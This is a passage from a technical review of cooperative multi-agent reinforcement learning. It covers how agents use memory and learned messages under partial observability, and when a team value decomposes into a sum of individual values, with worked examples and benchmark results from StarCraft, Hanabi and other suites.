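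One approach separates what every agent knows from what only one agent knows. *Information State Embedding in Partially Observable Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a shared belief over the state and all the agents' private information, given the common information and the strategies used so far. Every agent can calculate the same belief and combine it with its own private information to choose an action. Calculating it exactly requires a model of the task, which learning agents usually lack.

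No memory can hold what never reached the agent. The hidden state is a function of h_1, so for any hidden state c,

average of Var( X given c, a_1 ) ≥ average of Var( X given h_1, a_1 )

In the running example, the right-hand side is 6 regardless of the network's size. If clients' tastes are unrelated, remembering a thousand earlier clients doesn't help a barista who has learned nothing about the current client's taste.

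However, an agent can get information indirectly. A player in Fetch who saw its teammate leave the pickup point three steps ago can estimate where the teammate is now. A barista who sees a colleague talk to the client and then reach for the tea learns something about the client. Agents can learn from each other's actions without a message channel, provided they see and remember those actions.

### Training memory to track teammates

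The team reward is a weak signal for learning what to infer from memory. A recurrent network may retain the right evidence and still fail to work out a teammate's likely position from it. During centralised training, though, the algorithm has every agent's history and can use it to check what an agent should have inferred.

Cao, Yuan and colleagues (2021) used this in *LINDA*, a method that adds a model of each teammate to the agent's network. A GRU first summarises the local history. A second network turns the summary into one probability distribution per agent in the team, and a random sample from each becomes the agent's "awareness" of that teammate. The individual value Q_i then depends on these samples together with the summary. Training minimises the usual team error plus an extra term that rewards awareness for being informative about the teammate's actual history:

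total loss = Q-learning error of the team + β × (sum of the agents' awareness losses)

The number β sets the weight of the extra term. After training, each agent computes its awareness from its own history, without its teammates' histories. Two agents that can both see a third should end up with similar awareness of it, and an agent that saw a teammate one step ago should still have some awareness of that teammate.

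Cao and colleagues added LINDA to VDN, QMIX and QPLEX, and reported better learning in a foraging game and in SMAC, especially on hard maps. LINDA computes each agent's awareness of its teammates from the agent's local history, so it adds no information that the GRU did not already receive. Like the imitation method that helped units with no sight, it helps the network make better use of the same inputs.

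*Belief States for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2025) moves this training to an earlier stage. A model first learns to infer the hidden state from local histories, using a small amount of data that includes the true state. The agents then learn their values from the inferred beliefs and no longer need the true state, even in training. This suits a task where the full state is available only briefly, for example in a laboratory with extra cameras.

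SICA, the method in *Tacit Learning with Adaptive Information Selection for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024), selects useful information and trains agents to regenerate it for themselves. It beat its baselines in SMAC, SMACv2 and a football simulator, and in SMAC it also beat methods whose agents send messages. Those agents had messages in addition to their own histories, so SICA's lead cannot come from better information during play. They may have learned to use the messages badly, or the maps may have required little information from teammates.

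### Which kind of memory?

Transformers and state-space models are now alternatives to recurrent networks. A transformer weighs each past step in a stored sequence by its relevance, while a state-space model updates a hidden state by a mostly linear rule. Recent comparisons mostly test single agents, and their results differ on which architecture works best.

*RLBenchNet* (2025) recommends recurrent networks for short-term memory, transformers for complex tasks with long horizons, and the state-space model Mamba for the best balance of performance and compute use. In *Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Under Partial Observability* (2025), however, a recurrent network (a GRU) outperformed both a transformer and a state-space model on a simulated walker with flickering observations. That comparison gave every model a hidden state of 1,024 numbers, whereas transformers normally benefit from storing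 more as the sequence grows.

*Benchmarking Partial Observability in Reinforcement Learning with a Suite of Memory-Improvable Domains* (2025) tests what memory can recover by comparing agents with memory to agents that receive only the current observation and to agents that receive extra information about the state. Two recurrent methods and a transformer all scored between these two baselines. They may have fallen short of the upper baseline because the history lacks some of the extra information or because the networks failed to extract it, and scores alone cannot distinguish these causes. In a version of Battleship, the upper limit was instead a program that calculates the best move from a correct belief about the hidden ships. That program has no more information than the learning agent, so the agent's entire shortfall in this task comes from how it used its history.

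### Teams that manage without observations

Success with a recurrent network does not show that a task needs memory. Many of the original SMAC maps required agents to know little more than the current timestep, which is why SMACv2 randomised the starting positions in 2022.

Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2025), in *Remembering the Markov Property in Cooperative MARL*, argued that the problem was wider. They built a Prediction Game in which four agents each choose an action and also predict what the others are choosing. The team's reward is the accuracy of the predictions. Each agent sees only the previous actions of its two neighbours, so the game seems to demand a good model of the others. Tessera and colleagues also trained "blind" agents, which received no observations at all. They then replaced two of the trained agents with partners that followed a fixed routine:

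| Agents | Score with the team they trained with | Score with two fixed partners |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | 9.97 | 4.80 |
| Without memory | 9.59 | 4.04 |
| Recurrent, blind | 8.94 | 4.57 |
| Without memory, blind | 9.23 | 4.62 |

The blind agents did nearly as well as the others because the team had settled on conventions. When all the agents follow a known pattern of actions, each can predict what its teammates will do without observing them. In the four-part error, a convention removes the uncertainty about teammates' next actions, and it needs neither memory nor messages. This works only as long as the teammates keep to the convention, as the right-hand column shows.

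The same networks could learn to use memory when the task required it. Tessera and colleagues trained two new agents alongside two fixed partners from the start. A fixed partner might cycle through 1, 1, 1, 2, 2, 2, 3, 3, 3, starting each episode at a random point. An agent that sees only the partner's last action, say 2, cannot tell which repeat it was. Its best guess is another 2, which is right two times out of three. An agent that remembers the last few actions can count the repeats and be right every time. The recurrent agents learned to predict their partners well, those without memory did worse, and the blind ones failed.

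### An audit of 37 scenarios

The same group then checked how often common benchmarks require memory. In *Probing Dec-POMDP Reasoning in Cooperative MARL*, Tessera, Hinckeldey and colleagues (2026) examined 37 scenarios from seven suites. Among these, MPE consists of small tasks with moving particles. SMAX is a fast version of the StarCraft battles, with maps in the original style (V1) and the SMACv2 style (V2). In MaBrax, different agents control different parts of a robot's body. Hanabi is a card game in which players see everyone's cards except their own, and Overcooked puts the agents in a shared kitchen.

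They trained agents with two forms of PPO. In IPPO each agent has its own critic, and in MAPPO a central critic evaluates the whole team. Each form came with and without a GRU, and each combination had 10 training runs with different random seeds and settings tuned to the scenario. The agents did not share network weights. Memory counted as beneficial if it met two conditions:

- The recurrent agents earned significantly higher returns than matched agents without memory (p < 0.05 in a one-sided Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which compares the runs in pairs).
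- The recurrent agents' actions depended on their history beyond what the current observation explained.

The second condition uses *conditional mutual information*, written I(X; Y given Z), which measures how much X reveals about Y when Z is already known. For memory it is I(H; A given O), where H is the agent's hidden state, A its action and O its current observation. Three similar quantities apply to pairs of agents. The first measures how much agent i's history and observation help predict agent j's action beyond j's own history and observation. The second measures how strongly two agents' simultaneous actions are linked beyond what their current observations explain. The third measures how much agent i's past helps predict agent j's next action beyond j's own past.

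Such estimates can be positive by chance, so Tessera and colleagues recalculated each one after shuffling every agent's actions within each episode. A scenario passed if the real estimate was above the shuffled average for at least one agent under at least one training method.

| Suite | Memory raised returns | Teammate's information helped predict actions | Simultaneous actions were linked | A teammate's past helped predict actions |
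|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPE | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |
| SMAX V1 | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| SMAX V2 | 3 of 3 | 2 of 3 | 0 of 3 | 2 of 3 |
| MaBrax | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Hanabi | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 0 of 1 | 1 of 1 |
| Overcooked V1 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Overcooked V2 | 0 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 9 of 11 | 11 of 11 |
| All | 16 of 37 | 26 of 37 | 24 of 37 | 30 of 37 |

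Memory raised returns in 16 scenarios (43%), well above the two or so expected by chance at this threshold. Fifteen of the 16 are in MPE and SMAX, and memory helped in only one of the 22 scenarios in the other suites. Five of those 22 are Overcooked V1 layouts, where every agent sees the full state, so memory could not add any information. The recurrent agents did worse in several scenarios, with a median difference of −220 points in one Overcooked V1 layout and about −1,028 in a MaBrax task with a four-legged robot. This is probably because recurrent networks are harder to train.

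The SMAX V1 result may be compatible with the finding that a clock was enough on many of the original maps, although the two seem to conflict. A recurrent network can count steps, unlike a network without memory. If agents in SMAX also benefit from knowing the time, part of the gain there could come from counting steps rather than remembering enemies that have moved out of sight. The audit's measures do not separate these two uses of memory.

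In all 37 scenarios the agents' actions depended to some extent on history, including the 21 where memory did not raise returns. Networks apparently learn to depend on history whether or not it helps. The strength of this dependence is also a poor predictor of how much memory helps. Of the three MPE tasks, Simple Spread had the strongest dependence on history but the smallest gain from memory, at 2.5 points. In that task, agents must each cover a different landmark without communicating. The largest gain, 14.8 points, was in Speaker-Listener, where one agent knows the goal and guides the other over a narrow communication channel. The tasks are scored differently, so this comparison is only rough.

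The Hanabi result is the most surprising, because a hint about a card can matter many turns after a player gives it. The recurrent agents' median advantage was 0.28 points out of a possible 25, which was not significant. Tessera and colleagues attribute this to their training methods, which failed to make good use of recurrence in this game. They stress that they measured only the policies that IPPO and MAPPO happened to learn, so a stronger method might get more out of memory. How much the agents can see also matters. Tessera and colleagues note that players in the 2025 experiments, which also found almost no benefit from memory in Hanabi, could see the entire discard pile. A player who saw only the top card would have to remember the rest.

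The count of 26 scenarios in which a teammate's information helped predict actions needs more caution. In these teams, agent j picks its action using its own history and its own random draws. Once j's history and current observation are fully known, nothing about agent i can improve the prediction, so the exact value of the measure is zero in every scenario. Positive estimates must arise because it is hard to account for a long history with limited data. Shuffling does not fully correct for this, because it also breaks the link between j's actions and j's own history. The estimates may still reflect something real about the tasks, since the share of scenarios that passed rose from 1 in 5 in Overcooked V1 to 9 in 11 in V2, whose designers deliberately hid information from teammates. But they cannot show how often a message would help, because information that an agent lacks has no effect on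 its actions, however valuable it would be.

The 16 of 37 figure also reflects returns, not the accuracy of value estimates. If agents without memory already rank their actions correctly, the audit would record no benefit from memory, even if memory removed most of the error in the estimated value of each action.

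## How do agents learn what to tell each other?

However much agent 1 remembers in the running example, its error stays at 6, because it has never seen T. Its teammate has seen T and could send it. Write m_j for everything agent j receives from its teammates before it acts. This message becomes an extra input to agent j's individual value, so the sum becomes

Q(h, a) ≈ Q_1(h_1, m_1, a_1) + … + Q_n(h_n, m_n, a_n)

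Once the messages arrive, each agent can still choose its action using only its own term, but the agents now need a working channel during play as well as training.

A message containing T would help agent 1, but the teammate could send many other things, and nobody labels T as the useful one. The team earns reward only for what its members do, so the sender has to learn what to send from how its messages affect the receiver.

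### Training the sender through the receiver

With a *differentiable channel*, the sender's network turns its local history into a list of numbers, and the receiver's network takes those numbers as input. During training the two networks form one large network. The learning algorithm can therefore calculate how a small change in one of the sender's weights, θ, would change the team's error. If δ is the Q-learning target minus the current sum, the chain rule gives

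∂(δ²)/∂θ = −2δ × ∂Q_j/∂m_j × ∂m_j/∂θ

The middle factor is how much the receiver's value estimate changes with the message. The sender doesn't need its own reward, because training uses the receiver's error to adjust the sender's weights directly.

Suppose a cashier knows what the customer wants, with p = 1 for tea and p = −1 for coffee, and sends the barista the number m = wp. The barista estimates the value of tea as vm and of coffee as −vm. The right drink earns 1 and the wrong one −1, so the estimates are correct when vw = 1. Both weights start at 0.1. The customer wants tea and the barista makes it, which earns 1, but the barista's estimate for tea was 0.01. The derivative of the squared error with respect to w is −2 × 0.99 × 0.1 = −0.198, so training raises w, and it raises v for the same reason. Both keep growing until their product is 1.

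If v is 0, the barista ignores the message, so the cashier learns nothing. If w is 0, the message is always 0, so the barista has nothing to learn from. If both are 0, neither weight ever changes. Random starting weights avoid that exact case, but a receiver that barely reacts to messages early in training still gives the sender a very weak learning signal.

*Learning Communication Skills in Multi-task Multi-agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same principle to actor-critic agents. The receivers' policies and critics both take the messages as input, and the sender learns from the gradients of both.

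### Choosing messages as actions

A sender can also pick its message from a fixed list, the same way it picks an action. Each possible message then has an entry in the sender's value Q_i. This suits a channel that carries only symbols, or one that gradients cannot pass through.

*Wireless Communication Enhanced Value Decomposition for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Hu and Krishnamachari, 2026) uses both kinds of training at once. In its method, CLOVER, whether to transmit is an action with two options, while the content of the message is a list of numbers learned from gradients. The team's reward depends only on the game actions, so transmitting brings no immediate reward and is valuable only through its effect on later rewards.

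The sum makes this possible. Suppose the cashier's message arrives one step after the cashier sends it, and the barista already knows how to use it. The barista's best next value is 1 with the message and 0 without it. At γ = 0.9, the team's Q-learning target is therefore 0.9 if the cashier sends the message and 0 if the cashier stays silent. The barista's current history is the same in both cases, so only the cashier's term can account for the difference, and its value for "send" ends up 0.9 higher than for "stay silent". But until the barista has learned to use the message, both options are worth the same and the cashier has no reason to prefer sending.

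The sender can use a gradient to tell which way to adjust every number in a message after a single step. A sender that chooses among symbols has to try the alternatives and compare the results, and the number of alternatives grows quickly. If each of N agents can send or not send to each of the others, there are 2^(N(N−1)) possible patterns at every step (Vora, Puthumanaillam and colleagues, 2026, *SCoUT*), which is more than a million for five agents.

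Both approaches go back at least to 2016, when DIAL used a differentiable channel and RIAL a discrete one. CommNet, from the same year, broadcasts lists of numbers and averages them. Averaging is simple and works for any number of senders, but it loses information. For example, messages of 1 and −1 have the same average as two messages of 0. Hu and Krishnamachari instead pass each message through a small network and add up the outputs. If that network outputs both m and m², the sums are (0, 2) for the first pair and (0, 0) for the second, so the receiver can tell them apart. In a search task, agents with their encoder needed a mean of 18.7 steps, compared with 21.2 for agents that averaged messages.

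TarMAC (2019) lets each receiver decide how much weight to give each sender, by a mechanism called attention. In its usual form, receiver j computes a *query* q_j, and each sender i supplies a *key* k_i along with its content v_i:

α_ji = exp(q_j · k_i) / [ exp(q_j · k_1) + … + exp(q_j · k_n) ]

m_j = α_j1 v_1 + … + α_jn v_n

The weights α_ji are positive and add up to 1. A sender whose key matches the receiver's query contributes most of the message, so the same broadcast can produce different messages for different receivers.

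### The benefit appears in someone else's value

A useful message leaves the sender's situation unchanged and increases the reward the receiver can earn. The benefit therefore appears in the receiver's Q_j, but agent i decides whether to send the message. This makes it hard to credit the sender, and research on teams of language models has the same difficulty. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of credit assignment, lists credit for useful messages as an open question because current methods reward only task actions. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) found that explicit credit for individual messages was the rarest form of credit assignment among the methods it reviewed.

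A differentiable channel carries the error in the receiver's value estimates back to the sender, but training on that error favors messages that make the estimates more accurate, whether or not they improve the receiver's choices. Suppose going left is worth 5 and going right 4 when a teammate is carrying an item, and 1 and 0 when it isn't, with equal chances. A message about the item removes a variance of 4 from the estimate for each action, so training pushes the sender to report the item even though the receiver goes left either way.

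Amoh, Parker and Marrero (2026), in *Multi-Agent Decision-Focused Learning via Value-Aware Sequential Communication*, therefore add a training term based on how much a message raises the receiver's best value:

ΔQ_j(m_i) = max over a of Q_j(o_j, m_i, a) − max over a of Q_j(o_j, ∅, a)

Here ∅ is an empty message, a list of zeros. They state that ΔQ is zero for information that doesn't improve decisions, but this holds only on average. In the left-or-right example, the best value without a message is 3, so ΔQ is +2 for good news and −2 for bad news, although neither changes what the receiver does. A sender trained to maximise ΔQ could therefore drift towards always sending the good-news signal. This drift is limited because training keeps fitting the receiver's values to real returns, so a signal that has become meaningless gradually stops affecting them.

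Amoh and colleagues also deal with receivers that ignore their messages, the v = 0 case in the café. They penalise the value function whenever its estimates with and without a message are closer than some margin. The penalty keeps a gradient flowing to the sender, but it also penalises a receiver for ignoring a useless message.

Amoh and colleagues' method won 59% to 78% of games on four StarCraft maps, compared with 45% to 65% for SeqComm, which it builds on. It is hard to say how much of this improvement came from the new credit term. They report that removing the term reduced performance by 12%, but they give the same ablation figures for a hospital simulation and a StarCraft map.

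When an agent receives several messages at once, training has to separate their effects. Vora and colleagues compare the receiver's predicted value given all the messages with its predicted value when one is removed. They use the difference to train the sender's choice of whether to send a message and to whom. Their agents learn with PPO rather than value decomposition. Removing one message at a time fails to credit two teammates who send the same fact, because the receiver still has the fact when either message is removed.

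All these measures rely on a learned value function to estimate what would have happened otherwise. The estimate can be much better when researchers can go back and try the alternative. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) studied teams of language models in which everything a later agent reads is recorded. They replaced one message, reran the rest of the task and compared the final rewards. With four reruns per message, their ranking of alternative messages correlated at 0.69 with a reference ranking based on 16 reruns, compared with 0.29 for a learned critic trained on the same data. Two 16-rerun rankings correlated with each other at 0.73, so four reruns came close to the best measurable score. A simulator that can return to a saved state would allow the same test for game-playing agents, but the test would require many extra simulation steps.

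### Channels in the original value-decomposition networks

Sunehag and colleagues included differentiable channels among the designs they compared in 2017. In each player's network, the first layer turns the player's view of the grid into 32 numbers, which pass through a recurrent layer (an LSTM) and then a layer that outputs the values. They tried connecting the two players' networks in two places.

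A *low-level* channel comes before the recurrent layer. Each player receives the other's 32 numbers alongside its own, so its memory processes an encoding of both views. A *high-level* channel comes after the recurrent layer and carries the output of the sender's memory, so the message can summarise the sender's past but arrives too late to enter the receiver's memory. In both designs, the receiver's error also trains the sender's earlier layers. With the high-level channel, this error passes through most of the sender's network, which makes that design more centralised.

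The channels were part of the same comparison as before, with seven tasks and ten runs per design:

- In Switch, the players start at opposite ends of a map and each has to reach the other end. If they meet in a narrow corridor, one has to back out.
- In Fetch, they take turns carrying items.
- In Checkers, the apples-and-lemons game, the first player scores 10 for an apple and −10 for a lemon, while the second scores only 1 and −1. A wall of lemons stands between the players and the apples. The second player should eat the lemons that are in the way and leave the apples to the first.

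Sunehag and colleagues found that communication channels made learning harder, because each network then had to process input from two agents. But a channel could be very useful in Checkers, a game they had designed to test communication. A likely reason is that the right move for the second player depends on where the first player is and which apples it can reach, and neither player can see far.

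Agents learned faster overall with low-level channels than with high-level ones. Sunehag and colleagues did not test why. One possibility is that a low-level sender only has to encode what it sees now and the receiver can learn what to remember, while a high-level sender has to learn that on the receiver's behalf.

### Paying for every message

These channels transmit at every step, whether or not the receiver needs the message. *Learning Nearly Decomposable Value Functions via Communication Minimization* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2019) introduces NDQ ("nearly decomposable Q-functions"), which is meant to train agents that mostly act alone and send messages only when it helps. NDQ combines the agents' values with QMIX's mixing network.

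In NDQ, agent i's message to agent j is a random draw from a Gaussian distribution:

m_ij ~ N( μ, I ), where μ = f(h_i, j)

The encoder f sets the mean from the sender's history and the identity of the receiver. Each number in the message then gets independent noise with a variance of 1. Besides reducing the usual team error, the encoder should maximise, summed over receivers j,

I( a_j ; m_ij given h_j and the other messages to j ) − β × entropy( m_ij )

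The first part is a conditional mutual information, the kind of measure that Tessera and colleagues used in their audit. It rewards a message only for what it adds to the receiver's history and the other messages, so repeating a teammate's message gets no reward. The second part, weighted by β, penalises variety in the messages. Without this penalty, the encoder could give every history a distinct message, and nobody could tell which messages were safe to drop.

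Neither part is practical to compute exactly, so Wang and colleagues replaced each with a bound. For the first, they train a small extra network q to guess the receiver's action from its history and messages:

I( a_j ; m_ij given … ) ≥ average of log q( a_j given h_j, m_j )

Mutual information is the uncertainty about the action before the message minus the uncertainty after it. No guesser can score better on average than the true probabilities, so q's average score never understates the remaining uncertainty. The uncertainty before the message is never negative, so leaving it out cannot raise the total, and the result is a lower bound on the mutual information.

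Suppose the barista makes tea and coffee equally often. A message that reveals the order is worth 1 bit, but the bound gives 0. A useless message is worth 0 bits, and the bound gives −1. The bound is 1 bit too low in both cases, so maximising it still favours the revealing message. The derivation also assumes that, once all the histories are known, the noise in a message doesn't affect the receiver's action. This is only roughly true, since the receiver acts on the noisy message.

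The entropy needs different treatment. Penalising it directly would shrink the Gaussian's variance towards zero and break the calculation, which is why NDQ fixes the variance at 1. The entropy of a message whose history is known is then a constant, and subtracting it changes nothing:

entropy( m_ij ) − entropy( m_ij given h_i ) ≤ average of KL( N(μ, I) ‖ N(0, I) ) = average of ½|μ|²

KL is a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. With equal variances it reduces to half the squared length of the mean, so the penalty pulls every number in a message towards 0 unless it is worth its price. Altogether, training minimises

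team Q-learning error + λ × [ −average of log q( a_j given h_j, m_j ) + β × average of ½|μ|² ]

The encoder gets gradients from both parts: from the receiver's value through the differentiable channel, and from the bracket directly.

After training, a sender can drop any number whose mean is close to 0. The receiver fills the gap with a 0, using a short mask that indicates which numbers are missing. Since the noise is independent for each number, the sender can decide on each separately and, for example, send only one of three. Wang and colleagues call this cutting messages "bit by bit", although their bits are real numbers. How much agents send depends on the penalty weight β. On a small sensor task, β = 1 silenced every agent, while β = 0.00001 left two agents sending where one was enough.

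### Meeting at the end of a hallway

Wang and colleagues' hallway task shows what such a protocol can look like. Two agents start one to four squares from a shared goal, each in its own corridor. Each agent sees only its own position and can move left, move right or stay. The team receives a reward of 10 if both agents reach the goal at the same moment. If one arrives first, the episode ends with no reward.

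NDQ won all its games, even with 80% of the message bits cut, while QMIX lost about half. In one episode, agent A started four squares from the goal and agent B three. Both moved left without sending messages until B was next to the goal. B then sent a single number, 5.24, and kept sending it while waiting for A. When A was also next to the goal, it sent a number back, and they stepped in together. Until then, B could infer from A's silence that A was not ready.

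The task on which QMIX failed, as Wang and colleagues describe it, can be solved without messages. An agent that starts k squares from the goal can wait 4 − k steps and then walk there, so both agents arrive on step 4 every time. Each needs only its own starting position and a count of the steps, which a recurrent network can keep. QMIX did not find this convention, which is like those that let blind agents succeed in the Prediction Game. At least on this task, the agents could have done without the information in the messages, but the channel gave them a solution that was easier to learn.

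### StarCraft with short sight

Wang and colleagues ran a harder test on six StarCraft maps, cutting the units' sight range from 9 to 2. On several maps, the units also started in random places. On one map, a flying scout called an Overseer starts beside an enemy Roach. Ten Banelings, which attack by blowing themselves up, start elsewhere and have to find the Roach. On another, three Banelings must explode together to kill their target, because otherwise a Medivac heals it. Messages were three numbers long, and each method trained for 20 million steps with five random seeds.

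NDQ clearly outperformed QMIX, especially on the three maps that Wang and colleagues call highly random, including both Baneling maps. It also beat a combination of QMIX and TarMAC by a wide margin. The agents in that combination learned from the same team error through a differentiable channel, but they received no reward for informative messages and no penalty for long ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that this reward and penalty explain NDQ's advantage, although they ran the baselines with default settings.

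They then cut messages from the trained teams. Removing 80% had little effect on NDQ, while removing the 80% with the lowest attention weights clearly hurt QMIX with TarMAC. NDQ's win rates collapsed when they removed every message, so NDQ did depend on the remaining 20%.

The team trained with messages for 20 million steps and never had to manage without them, so its collapse when messages are removed does not measure how much the maps require communication. QMIX, which trained without messages, is a fairer comparison, but the gap could reflect missing information, harder learning, or both. Hong and colleagues' blind units won far more often after better training, with no new information. The case for missing information is strongest on the maps with an Overseer, where only the scout has the enemy's location at the start.

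A small control task supports the claim that NDQ can learn not to send messages. Two agents search for landmarks in separate rooms, and nothing one sees matters to the other. NDQ scored 96.0 both with and without its messages. QMIX with TarMAC got the same scores, so the task does not show any advantage for NDQ's penalty.

### What the 2026 methods changed

Later methods keep the basic design, in which each agent uses messages to estimate its own value and a sum or a mixing network combines the estimates. They change what trains the sender, how the mixer uses the channel, or who designs the messages.

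MARC, the method in *Robust and Efficient Communication for Multi-Agent Learning* (Pina, De Silva and Artaud, 2026), adds attention-based messages to VDN or QMIX. During training, a recurrent network predicts each agent's next observation from past observations and messages, and the prediction error helps train the sender. To justify this, Pina and colleagues prove that knowing past messages never increases uncertainty about the next observation. The same is true of knowing any variable, including random noise, so the evidence for the method has to come from experiments.

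MARC helped VDN a lot on a map where 2 Colossi fight 64 Zerglings, but only a little on one where 3 Stalkers fight 5 Zealots. Pina and colleagues also used a hunting game in which four agents chase two prey. The team gains 20 points when at least two agents make a catch together, and loses 2, 3 or 4 points, depending on the version, when one agent tries alone. At the two higher penalties, agents without messages failed, and only MARC and CommNet solved the task. CommNet has no prediction loss, so the channel itself seems to have mattered more in this game than the new way of training it.

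CLOVER changes the mixing network as well as the sender. During training, its mixer receives a graph of which agents received whose messages over a simulated radio link, and can combine the agents' values differently for each graph. The mixer is still monotonic, so the actions that maximize each agent's own value also maximize the team's estimated value. With four agents searching for prey on a 10-by-10 grid, CLOVER took 19.7 steps, QMIX without messages took 25.0, and QMIX with TarMAC took 43.0.

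The graph contributed less to CLOVER's improvement over QMIX than the agents and their messages did, although Hu and Krishnamachari present it as an important source of that improvement. In their ablation, which put an ordinary QMIX mixer on CLOVER's agents, the search took 21.4 steps. So the agents and their messages accounted for 3.6 of the 5.3 steps saved relative to QMIX, and the graph for 1.7.

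*SACHI* (Gupta, Hare and colleagues, 2026) uses several layers of attention between the agents, so that each agent's internal representation includes relevant information from its teammates before it computes Q_i. QMIX then mixes the values. On all five tasks, SACHI matched or beat the best of twelve baselines. In comparisons with equal numbers of parameters, Gupta and colleagues traced the gain to how far the weights depended on the content of the messages. Each agent must still receive an encoding of its teammates' current observations during play, because Q_i depends on them, although Gupta and colleagues describe the agents as needing no explicit communication.

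LMAC departs most from the other methods because it doesn't train a sender. In *LLM-Guided Communication for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Bae, Park and colleagues (2026) give a language model a description of the task and of every number in the agents' observations, and the model writes the protocol as a short program. They then train a decoder to reconstruct the true state from each agent's history, with and without the messages. The language model receives a report of what the agents still cannot reconstruct and revises the program, first to fill gaps and then to even out differences between agents.

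On the map with one Overseer and ten Banelings, the first program had the Overseer broadcast the Roach's position relative to itself, which was of limited use to a Baneling that didn't know where the Overseer was. The second program added the Overseer's position and recent history, and the third added a fixed reference point and the identities of the units each agent could see. The average win rate over four maps that require communication was 68.5% with the first program, 77.8% with the second and 82.9% with the third. The method avoids the credit problem because it doesn't require sending error back to a sender, but it depends on observations that someone can describe in words.

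Bae and colleagues also tested older methods on SMACv2. These are win rates in per cent after 3 million steps, in battles of five against five:

| Method | Terran | Protoss | Zerg |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX, no messages | 61.7 | 48.4 | 34.8 |
| Every agent receives all observations | 18.4 | 16.9 | 6.8 |
| TarMAC | 29.7 | 22.6 | 15.5 |
| NDQ | 59.2 | 48.0 | 38.8 |
| LMAC | 67.9 | 58.0 | 42.2 |
| QMIX with the true state during play | 64.8 | 56.4 | 40.1 |

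Agents that received all their teammates' observations did far worse than QMIX agents, which received nothing from their teammates. They could have matched QMIX by ignoring the extra input, so the difficulty was in learning, as it had been with the first VDN channels. Training also lasted only three million steps, compared with 20 million in the original NDQ experiments, and longer training might help the methods with more input to sort through.

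Bae and colleagues attribute LMAC's small lead over QMIX with the true state to the way LMAC's agents compress what they receive, since the lead cannot come from better information. Each agent's network encodes its history and messages into a short code, and a training term penalises anything in the code that is lost when it is decoded and re-encoded. On the four communication maps, removing that term lowered the average win rate from 82.9% to 66.5%. Going back to the language model's first program caused a smaller drop, so teaching the receivers to read the messages mattered at least as much as improving their content.

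## When is the team value exactly a sum of individual values?

Memory and messages give an agent more information for estimating its individual value, but the sum of individual values can differ from the team value even when no agent lacks information. In the lifting game, for example, no sum can match the rewards of 10 when two agents lift, 1 when one does and 0 when none do.

### Three claims about the sum

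The statement that a team value "decomposes" can mean any of these:

- The sum is *exact*: it equals the team value for every joint history and joint action.
- The sum is the *best additive fit*: no other sum has a smaller average squared error on the training data.
- The sum *ranks correctly*: the joint action it puts first really is the best one, which is what greedy agreement requires.

An exact sum is also a best fit and ranks correctly. None of the other implications hold.

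Exactness is easy to check for two agents. Write z_1 for agent 1's history and action together, and z_2 for agent 2's. If all combinations can occur, the sum can be exact only if

Q(z_1, z_2) − Q(z_1′, z_2) = Q(z_1, z_2′) − Q(z_1′, z_2′)

for every choice of the four arguments. In words, a change on agent 1's side must be worth the same whatever is happening on agent 2's side. The lifting game fails this test.

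*Revisiting Some Common Practices in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2022) uses a smaller example, the XOR game, in which two agents earn 1 if they choose different actions and 0 if they choose the same one. No sum is exact here either. An inexact sum can still lead the team to earn 1 every time, if agent 1's value favours action 1 and agent 2's favours action 2. But if the agents try all four combinations equally often, the best-fitting sum gives every combination ½, and agents that break the ties at random earn only ½ on average.

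### What the best fit puts into each term

Suppose agent 2's term is fixed. Agent 1's term then has to predict what is left of the team value after subtracting agent 2's term, and under squared error the best prediction is the average:

Q_1(h_1, a_1) = E[ Q(h, a) − Q_2(h_2, a_2) given h_1, a_1 ]

The same condition applies to agent 2 with the roles reversed, and any pair of terms that meets both conditions is a best additive fit.

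*Towards Understanding Linear Value Decomposition in Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2020) solves these conditions for n agents that collect their data independently and whose observations reveal the state. Each agent's term is the average team target given its own observation and action, minus (n − 1)/n of the overall average, plus an arbitrary offset, with the offsets summing to zero across agents. In the lifting game with equal weights, lifting earns 5.5 on average, waiting earns 0.5, and the overall average is 3. With two agents and zero offsets, we subtract half of the overall average, so lifting gets 4 and waiting gets −1. The sums are 8 when both agents lift, 3 when one lifts and −2 when neither does, which is the same closest sum as before.

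The averages are misleading when an action is good only if the other agents choose a rare combination of actions. Castellini, Oliehoek and colleagues (2019), in *The Representational Capacity of Action-Value Networks for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, trained networks on 100,000 random joint actions in several single-step games. In one, the Platonia dilemma, a team of six earns 6 if exactly one agent sends a telegram and 0 otherwise. When a given agent sends, the team earns 0.19 on average, because the other five are rarely all idle. When that agent is idle, the team averages 0.94. The best additive fit therefore favours idling for everyone. It assigns 2.81 to nobody sending and 2.06 to a single sender, when the true values are 0 and 6. Castellini and colleagues also tried terms that covered two or three agents at a time, but none of their designs gave the correct value for nobody sending.

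The best fit also depends on how the agents choose actions while the data is collected. In another of their games, the team earns 6 if all six agents choose a certain action, 0 if only some do, and 3 if none do. If each agent chooses that action with probability p, the best fit gives it the highest value only when 6p⁵ > 3(1 − p)⁵, which means p above about 0.47. With three actions chosen uniformly, p is one third, so a team that follows the fit earns 3 instead of 6. A sum that gave the good action 1 and the others 0 would lead to the right choice, although it fits the rewards less well. Castellini and colleagues point out that lower reconstruction error does not imply better decisions.

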